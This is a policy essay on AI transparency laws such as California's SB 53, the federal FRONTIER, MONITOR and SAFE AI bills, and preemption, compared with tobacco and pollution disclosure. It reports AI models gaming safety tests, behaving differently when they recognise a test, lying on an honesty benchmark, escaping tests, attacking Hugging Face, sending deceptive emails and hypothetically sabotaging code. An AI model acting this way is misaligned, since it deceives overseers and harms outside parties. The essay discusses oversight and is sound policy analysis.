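Residents were probably not the main cause, since Fung and colleagues found that home buyers rarely saw the data when choosing where to live and had trouble judging the risks from it. Investors reacted faster. *Pollution as News*, a 1995 study by James Hamilton, found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the first figures came out. The law also made chief executives sign the reports, and some said this was the first time they had focused on their company's total toxic pollution.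 SB 53's quarterly summaries could similarly affect an AI developer's managers, who might otherwise never see the risks from internal models in one place.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because factories could estimate their releases instead of measuring them. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared the companies' figures with readings from government air monitors. Large reported reductions did not always match the readings. For lead and nitric acid, the first digits of the reported numbers also did not follow the pattern they expected in accurate data. Other pollution rules became stricter during the same years, so the real reductions can't all be attributed to the inventory.

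Outsiders cannot test an AI model that only its developer uses, whereas they can at least sample the air outside a factory.

Food labels show that companies can misreport even when a government laboratory could easily catch them. When the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products in 1994, 48 percent misstated their vitamin A and C content, according to Shen and colleagues. The agency later stopped random sampling and obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels from 1998 to 2008. Overreporting can also be a problem. After companies had to label sesame as an allergen, more of them listed it as an ingredient, because they were less likely to be penalized for declaring too much than too little.

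### Who reads the disclosures?

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two American law professors, think disclosure mandates usually fail the people they are meant to help. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they argue that consumers face far too many disclosures, lack the expertise to use them, and often don't want to make the decisions that lawmakers expect of them. Simplifying each form doesn't solve this, because people still face hundreds of them. According to Shen and colleagues, a federal home loan alone can involve 50 disclosure forms, which have not stopped predatory lending.

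Regulators, journalists and investors are usually considered the real audience for disclosures. For example, American banks must publish data about their mortgage lending. Few borrowers consult it, but Fung and colleagues explain that community groups and federal regulators use it to look for discrimination. Banks become especially sensitive to this data when they want to merge, because they must then satisfy rules on lending to local communities.

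Shen and colleagues similarly want AI developers to write data disclosures for journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can explain them to everyone else. The Midas Project has already used OpenAI's documents in this way, pointing out missing risk tiers that few ordinary customers would have noticed.

I find this answer convincing for AI, but it means judging the laws by what experts can do with the disclosures. Experts need comparable details and someone with power who will listen. The community groups had both, because banks reported in a standard form and needed approval to merge. Nonprofits that use SB 53 disclosures don't get them in a standard form, and the law has no point at which a developer needs the state's permission. Weil and colleagues add that such groups may have different agendas from the people they claim to represent.

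They also say governments should consider another approach when experts have no agreed measures, when nobody can communicate the risk clearly, or when the responsible agency lacks the capacity to run the system. Frontier AI meets the first condition for questions such as how likely a model is to escape human control, but not for simpler ones, such as whether a company ran a promised test and how many trials it used.

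Written disclosures may encourage honesty even if few people read them at first. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators can return to the written record if claims later prove false. The paper concedes that a developer could understate its risks if no outsider can check them. The threat of being held to the record is therefore strongest where someone is likely to discover the truth, and, as the Nike case suggested, it can also lead companies to disclose less.

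### What cigarette makers kept back

Bommasani and colleagues used the history of consumer products and energy to argue that policymakers should draw on companies' expertise but check their safety claims independently. For example, in 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the published research and concluded that it tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In January 1954 the major cigarette companies told readers of more than 400 newspapers that there was no proof smoking caused the disease.

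From 1966, American cigarette packs had to carry a warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The law did not require companies to disclose their own research, and millions of pages of internal documents became public only through lawsuits, mostly in the 1990s. SB 53 improves on this by requiring large developers to summarise their own assessments of catastrophic risk. But because the company writes the summary, it can still leave out damaging internal findings like those in Teague's review of smoking and cancer.

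Tobacco also shows how companies can improve a published number without making a product safer. For decades, American cigarette advertisements listed tar and nicotine levels measured by a smoking machine. Manufacturers put tiny holes in the filters, which diluted the smoke with air and lowered the machine's readings. Smokers often covered the holes with their fingers or lips, or inhaled more deeply, so they took in far more tar and nicotine than advertised.

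An AI developer could similarly train a model to perform well on a known safety test without making it behave better elsewhere. Models that recognise tests make this worse, since they may behave differently when they are not being tested. A law that requires developers to publish a particular score could therefore make that score a less reliable measure of safety, unless independent testers keep changing the questions.

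### How AI companies' documents have changed

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) provides a baseline from just before SB 53 took effect. It scored 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria, drawn partly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Many frameworks used noncommittal phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions. A company that adopted the best practice of every competitor would have scored 54 percent, so the strictness of the criteria doesn't fully explain the low scores.

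Scoring the frameworks again would be an easy way to see whether they have become more specific, but no repeat appears to be public. The best available evidence comes from Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, who examined how commitments changed between versions. Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive frameworks from seven companies, matching each promise in the old version with its counterpart in the new one. Half of the new versions came out before SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and half afterwards:

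| | Six revisions before 2026 | Six revisions in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Old commitments weakened, removed or moved to another document | 113 | 117 |
| Old commitments strengthened | 31 | 45 |
| New commitments | 52 | 121 |
| Important changes that the company's own account did not clearly identify | 60% | 67% |

The last row leaves out xAI, which published no account of its changes.

The frameworks now cover more, but companies have weakened many more of their existing commitments than they have strengthened. Weakening made up 78 percent of the changes to existing commitments before 2026 and 72 percent afterwards. This is evidence against the hope that the law would make commitments firmer, and also against blaming the law for the trend, since companies were already weakening their commitments.

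The rise in new commitments could be an early effect of the laws, since SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must cover. But 57 of the 121 new commitments came from a single revision by Meta. Counting commitments also gives a minor procedure the same weight as a promise to stop developing a dangerous model.

A legal minimum seems to have given Microsoft a reason to do less than it had promised. The company had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, but in 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months "to align with regulatory obligations". SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice both call for a review at least once a year.

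xAI's framework dated December 30, 2025 still required a model to lie less than half the time on the MASK honesty test, a threshold that xAI's coding model had exceeded. In the next version, dated June 30, 2026, xAI replaced this threshold, which outsiders could check, with general language about acceptable risk. By then, SB 53 had made such promises enforceable against large developers. The law also requires a large developer to justify any material modification within 30 days, but Zhu found no published explanation.

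Meta was more open about a major change. Its old framework ruled out releasing a model in the "high" risk category, while the new one allows release if Meta has strong evidence that safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta listed this in its change log, so readers can find it without comparing two long documents.

The accounts that companies published with eight of the revisions left out 30 percent of the important changes and described another 34 percent only vaguely. Companies were also less likely to clearly identify a promise they had weakened than one they had strengthened. Google DeepMind's announcement, for example, said that it had "sharpened" its risk levels, but one of the new definitions had lost a numerical example, a doubling in the speed of AI progress.

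Zhu's results call for some caution because AI models from Anthropic helped classify the changes, including changes to Anthropic's own framework, and no second person classified them independently. The models' classifications often differed from Zhu's on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part, though the overall direction of the results was similar. The dividing date is also imperfect because some companies revised their frameworks in late 2025, already knowing the new rules were coming. Zhu does not claim that the law caused any of the differences.

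The evidence on training data suggests that penalties matter. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for the training-data summaries that EU law had required for new models since the previous August (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI, and four from smaller or more open projects. The Swiss AI Initiative's was the best. A similar document from Microsoft got a D for transparency and an F for usefulness, though Microsoft may not have meant it as the required summary.

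At that point the Commission could not yet fine anyone for a missing summary. By contrast, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all posted disclosures around the time California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect that month. The summary California requires is also much easier to write, so the threat of penalties may explain only part of the difference. There appears to be no comparable count of the EU summaries since enforcement began in August 2026.

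The Californian documents show that a developer can cover every required topic without giving much detail. The law firm Goodwin (2026) found that OpenAI's document touched on all 12 topics, but LawAI, a legal research institute, considered it especially general. Goodwin expected other developers to base their disclosures on the first ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. If regulators accept those, the least detailed could become the industry standard.

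### What researchers could measure next

Nobody appears to have measured whether system cards have become more specific, or shorter and vaguer, since the laws took effect. Page counts alone would not answer this, because a company can fill 50 pages with vague claims or report a useful result in one table.

A study could collect the original version of every system card the largest developers have published since January 2024. Two people who didn't know the company or date would check whether each safety claim includes the number of trials, the version tested and a threshold set in advance. The researchers would then compare claims about catastrophic risks, which SB 53 requires large developers to cover, with claims in the same cards about subjects it doesn't require them to cover, such as medical accuracy.

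Suppose that before 2026, 30 percent of claims about catastrophic risks and 30 percent of claims about other subjects gave the number of trials. If those shares later rose to 50 percent and 40 percent, the laws might explain the 10-point difference. But companies might also have written more about catastrophic risks because their models had become more dangerous, or because the EU's Code asks for similar information. Researchers could partly account for these other explanations by checking whether the gap started to grow before the laws took effect, or whether it followed the release of particular models.

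Better documents would not prove that companies behave more safely. No public study has measured whether the laws have led developers to test longer, delay more releases or contain their agents better. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra while SB 53 was in force, but outsiders can't tell whether the law affected that decision.

To study whether the laws change companies' conduct, researchers would need internal records from before and after the laws took effect, such as the dates of safety tests, the decisions that followed, and the number of escapes per thousand test runs. There are too few frontier developers for a simple comparison to detect a small effect, and most became subject to the laws at the same time.

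A regulator could avoid part of this problem by running an experiment. If there were ten developers and each one's framework covered ten subjects, there would be 100 pairs of developer and subject. The regulator could pick 50 pairs at random, ask detailed questions about those, and check a year later whether developers had changed their practices more on the subjects it had asked them about. Because every developer would already have the same duty to publish, the experiment would test only the effect of the regulator's questions.

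## Should governments require more than disclosure?

Compulsory disclosure may change companies' documents more than their conduct, so some lawmakers want governments to have the power to test models or stop a release. Others think this would be premature, and some think California's existing rules already go too far.

The argument for requiring only disclosure for now is that AI changes too fast for detailed rules. Dean Ball and John Bailey use this argument to defend SB 53. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes outside verification of AI. In an endorsement that Capitol Releases reproduces, he similarly says that the technology is hard to measure and "moves faster than any law can keep up with". But he wants to go beyond disclosure by having competing private verifiers check the companies.

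Supporters of letting governments block models think companies have had long enough to regulate themselves. "No industry gets to police itself", says Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) draws the same lesson from Congress's failure to regulate social media. Some Republicans also support such a power. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee responsible for technology, supports a "kill switch" for models that go rogue, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

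The Trump administration has argued for a light national rule that replaces state laws, including those on model development. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, makes a similar case, calling a patchwork of state rules "costly, confusing, and self-defeating".

### What they disagree about

People who expect dangerous models in ten years have time to study disclosures before deciding whether to require more. But *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that some people expect AI to be able to train a more powerful successor on its own as soon as next summer. California's annual incident summaries begin in January 2027, so lawmakers would have only one round of them to study before then.

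Rapid change is also a problem for disclosure laws. Just over six months after SB 53 took effect, its definition of a critical safety incident failed to cover the attack on Hugging Face.

The camps also disagree about whether officials can judge a model. Testers can show that a model is dangerous by finding one reliable way to make it help with a weapon. They can't easily show that it is safe, because even thousands of trials could miss a rare failure, and the model might behave differently after the test. An emergency power to stop a model found to be dangerous is therefore easier to use well than a licence that certifies safety.

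Officials would also need enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a federal test of models before release would constrain developers only to the extent that the testing centre had the people and tools to keep up. It adds that with roughly five frontier laboratories to test, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

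The costs of intervening too much and too little fall on different people. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year from one model and the government suspends it for 90 days, so the developer loses about $2.5 billion. If the suspension prevented an accident that would have caused $1 billion in damage, the threshold in SB 53, it would have cost more than it saved. If the accident would have caused $500 billion in damage, the suspension would be worthwhile even at a 0.5 percent chance of the accident.

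This calculation leaves out deaths, and it overstates the cost to society because many customers would buy from a competitor instead. Still, it explains why people who imagine different worst cases can disagree about whether to block a model after seeing the same test results. Most of the harm from a mistaken release could fall on strangers rather than on the developer, which bears most of the loss from a mistaken suspension.

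### Three bills in Congress

Three federal proposals would go well beyond disclosure. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). They are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which she revised in November; Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he introduced on December 3; and the SAFE AI Act, which Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have published as a discussion draft.

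| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the model | Licensed private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the company |
| What a developer could have to reveal, and to whom | Framework, model reports and redacted audits to the public; incidents to the regulator; unredacted records to verifiers | The model, for assessment before release | The model, to government evaluators before internal or outside use; also safety frameworks and incident reports |
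| What could follow a refusal | Up to $1 million per violation per day | No approval, so no lawful release | Civil penalties |

The FRONTIER entries for disclosures and fines come from the July version, which Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes in its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Under that version, verifiers could see a very large developer's unredacted records "at any time". If they found an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce.

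The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

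A daily fine is much stronger than SB 53's single penalty, but a rich company could still afford it for a while. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day. If it refused to give a verifier one set of records for 60 days, the maximum fine would be $60 million, little more than a day's revenue.

Requiring a licence gives the regulator more bargaining power than a disclosure law does. A developer that needs approval before selling its model has a reason to answer the regulator's questions quickly, because an unanswered question delays the sale. Under a disclosure law, it can sell the model while it disputes the question. Licensing also gives officials more power to punish a company they dislike. The limits in the July FRONTIER Act, such as expiry dates, court review and reports to Congress, are meant to make that harder.

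Approval before release would not by itself have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because one of the models was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The SAFE AI draft would cover such models by requiring tests before a company uses them internally. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against outsiders, which would shift some of the cost of accidents from the victims to the companies.

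Another Senate bill, from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would go further by requiring developers to supply code, training data and model weights on request, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. Developers that did not comply could not deploy an advanced model and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported in September that the two senators were pressing for a vote. Collecting the weights would create the security risk that testing on a developer's own computers avoids.

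None of these proposals is law. Bills that haven't passed expire when the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, so their sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them. The draft SAFE AI Act delays most of its measures by 18 months, so even if it became law that month, they would not begin until July 2028. Only the emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately.

### Disclosing how AI builds AI

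The SAFE AI draft would let the federal testing centre limit how fast a developer's models improve and require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the centre could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Officials would need to know how much AI research is already automated before they could enforce such limits.

In October, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a framework that would require developers to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, giving the US government a closer look at the practice (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

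A single percentage for how much of a developer's work is done by AI would be easy to misread. Anthropic said in a securities filing that its model Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026. The company also estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August. A developer could choose whichever measure suited it, so a disclosure rule would need to define the work and specify who rates it. It would also help to ask which decisions still need a person's approval, and how often that person rejects the AI's proposal.

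This information would be valuable to competitors, especially if it revealed which parts of its research a company had automated. The company could give the details to the regulator and publish only the trend.

### Permission in China

China already requires companies to assess certain AI services and file them with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before the public can use them. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply this requirement to services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Officials test the models and can delay a launch, so in practice the filing works much like a licence.

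A Chinese technical standard from 2024 sets out what the assessment covers. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions on 31 kinds of risk, including content that violates "core socialist values". It then checks the model's answers to at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 percent must be acceptable. Much of the list concerns political control, which a democratic government should not copy, but it also includes discrimination and violations of privacy.

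The public sees little of the process. The regulator publishes lists of approved services with the name of the model, the company, its location and the filing date, and services must display their filing number. The lists leave out failed applications and test results, so a user can learn that a model passed, but not how well it did or which questions it answered. The measures also exempt services that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, so a model in internal testing could be exempt.

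American approval could become just as opaque. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, and the White House has refused to publish the framework it uses to test models. A licensing law would have to require officials to publish their criteria and reasons, because the public learns very little from a licence alone.

### Inspectors inside the laboratory

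Several governments are considering permanent inspectors, who could see problems that a short test would miss. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. Schiff called "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions. In December, California lawmakers proposed stationing independent safety auditors inside AI companies, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

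An inspector in OpenAI's offices might have seen the warnings in May and June 2026 that agents were escaping from tests, but outside testers who arrived shortly before a release would have been too late.

But inspectors also need to act on what they see. American bank supervisors had extensive access to Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review found that they had failed to make the bank fix its problems quickly enough. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks.

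Inspectors who spend years at one company may also come to see its risks as normal. The US nuclear regulator limits this by moving the inspectors it stations at power plants to another site after several years. Rotation would be harder in AI because there are so few companies and experts.

Access alone also wouldn't address Martino Lena's objection that developers define safety for themselves. An EU team might watch OpenAI follow its framework perfectly and still have no standard for judging whether the framework was strict enough.

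### Can Washington override the states?

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. According to CSIS, the order created a task force to challenge those laws in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the administration recommended a national law that would regulate AI lightly and override existing and future state AI laws.

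The order doesn't override any state law by itself. Under the US Constitution, federal law can override ("preempt") state law, but it normally has to come from Congress or from an agency using power that Congress gave it. Congress has passed no law on frontier AI safety that clearly conflicts with SB 53, and compliance with the June 2026 order on testing models is voluntary. The funding threat is limited because officials generally can't attach conditions to grants unless Congress has authorised them.

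The task force's other main argument is that state AI laws interfere with interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade excessively. Developers sell the same models nationwide, so California's rules affect what they do in other states.

SB 53's effect outside California is probably not enough to invalidate it. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although nearly all the pork sold in the state comes from elsewhere. The Court refused to treat state laws as almost automatically invalid when they change how businesses operate in other states. SB 53 applies equally to companies inside and outside California,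 and most of the largest developers are based there.

The argument would be stronger if states made conflicting demands. A company can publish the same framework for California, New York and Illinois, but if one state required it to publish certain test questions and another required it to keep them secret, it couldn't comply with both. A state limit on computing power could also be easier to challenge than a disclosure duty, because it would directly restrict research in other states. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that a new California bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would limit the computing resources organisations can use.

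Only Congress can settle the matter for every state, and its proposals have become much friendlier to the states:

- In 2025 it considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it.
- In June 2026 Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden certain state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
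- In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which narrowed this to new state duties on catastrophic risk, such as audits and incident reports.
- In November Trahan's revision changed the federal rules to a floor, so states could go further.

The June draft drew opposition even from people who liked its safety rules. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but harmful overall because it overrode so many state laws. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner, in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". If federal law required incident reports within 72 hours, California could still demand them within 24 if that rule were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling.

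According to Capitol Releases, the narrower July version won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft. However, Obernolte has not formally joined the November version. Preemption of state laws had been part of the bargain for lawmakers who wanted a single national rule, so the bill could lose Republican votes without it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that still offers that bargain, combining a power to block models with an override of state laws.

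Replacing state laws with a federal one could also leave developers with no duty to publish anything. This could happen if Congress overrode SB 53 and imposed similar federal disclosure duties, a court then struck those duties down as compelled speech, and the federal law didn't provide for SB 53 to take effect again.

I think a federal floor is the better choice while nobody knows which rules work. States have already tried different deadlines, penalties and audits, and a uniform rule would end those experiments before anyone learned much from them.

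### What OpenAI asked California to change

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI was the first major laboratory to seek changes to the law. The company wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and wants developers to monitor these models for potential serious incidents. It also wants stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development.

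OpenAI defines those incidents narrowly. The model's conduct must be capable of getting past an outside party's security controls and compromising that party's confidential information. The attack on Hugging Face and the intrusions that Anthropic disclosed would fit this definition. A model that put hidden flaws in its own developer's code would not, because it would not have attacked anyone outside the company. A model that created fake GitHub accounts and sent deceptive emails, as models did in British government tests, probably would not fit either, unless it also broke through somebody's security.

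California could accept the extension to models in training but not the definition. If the law covered any escape from a test, it would also cover OpenAI's early warnings in May and June.

### Do these rules protect the largest companies?

When OpenAI or Anthropic asks for regulation, critics suspect "regulatory capture", in which rules end up serving the industry they are supposed to control. They argue partly that compliance costs weigh more on smaller developers. A $5 million annual audit, for example, would take 1 percent of revenue from a developer that earns $500 million but only 0.025 percent from one that earns $20 billion. A slow licensing process could do more harm to new competitors, because established companies' models would already be on sale.

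Supporters of the FRONTIER Act answer that its duties grow with the size of the company. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor of the July version, says that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That version required audits only of companies with more than $50 million in revenue that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. Three $5 million audits would add at most 1.5 percent to that spending. The bill required permanent verifiers only at companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending.

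This answers the charge about audit costs well, but not the charge that large companies ask for rules that are easy on themselves. Anthropic has privately offered Congress its own draft bill, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises. The bill would let the government block a model only if there were an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. It would also override some state AI laws and let companies pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Anthropic confirmed the draft and called its policies "sensible".

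The threshold of 50 people or $1 billion already appears in SB 53, so Anthropic did not invent it for its own benefit. But SB 53 uses it mainly to determine what companies must report on, while Anthropic's draft would use it to determine when the government may act. If officials had learned of the escapes in June, the draft would have let them stop OpenAI's tests only if they could show that something far worse than the attack on Hugging Face was imminent.

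CSIS finds that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that resemble existing industry practice became law. Regulatory capture could explain this pattern, but so could legislators' preference for measures that companies had already shown they could carry out. A company's support for a rule is therefore weak evidence of whether the rule is good. It would be more informative to see whether OpenAI and Anthropic support provisions that would burden them, such as government evaluators in their offices and liability for harm their models cause to third parties.
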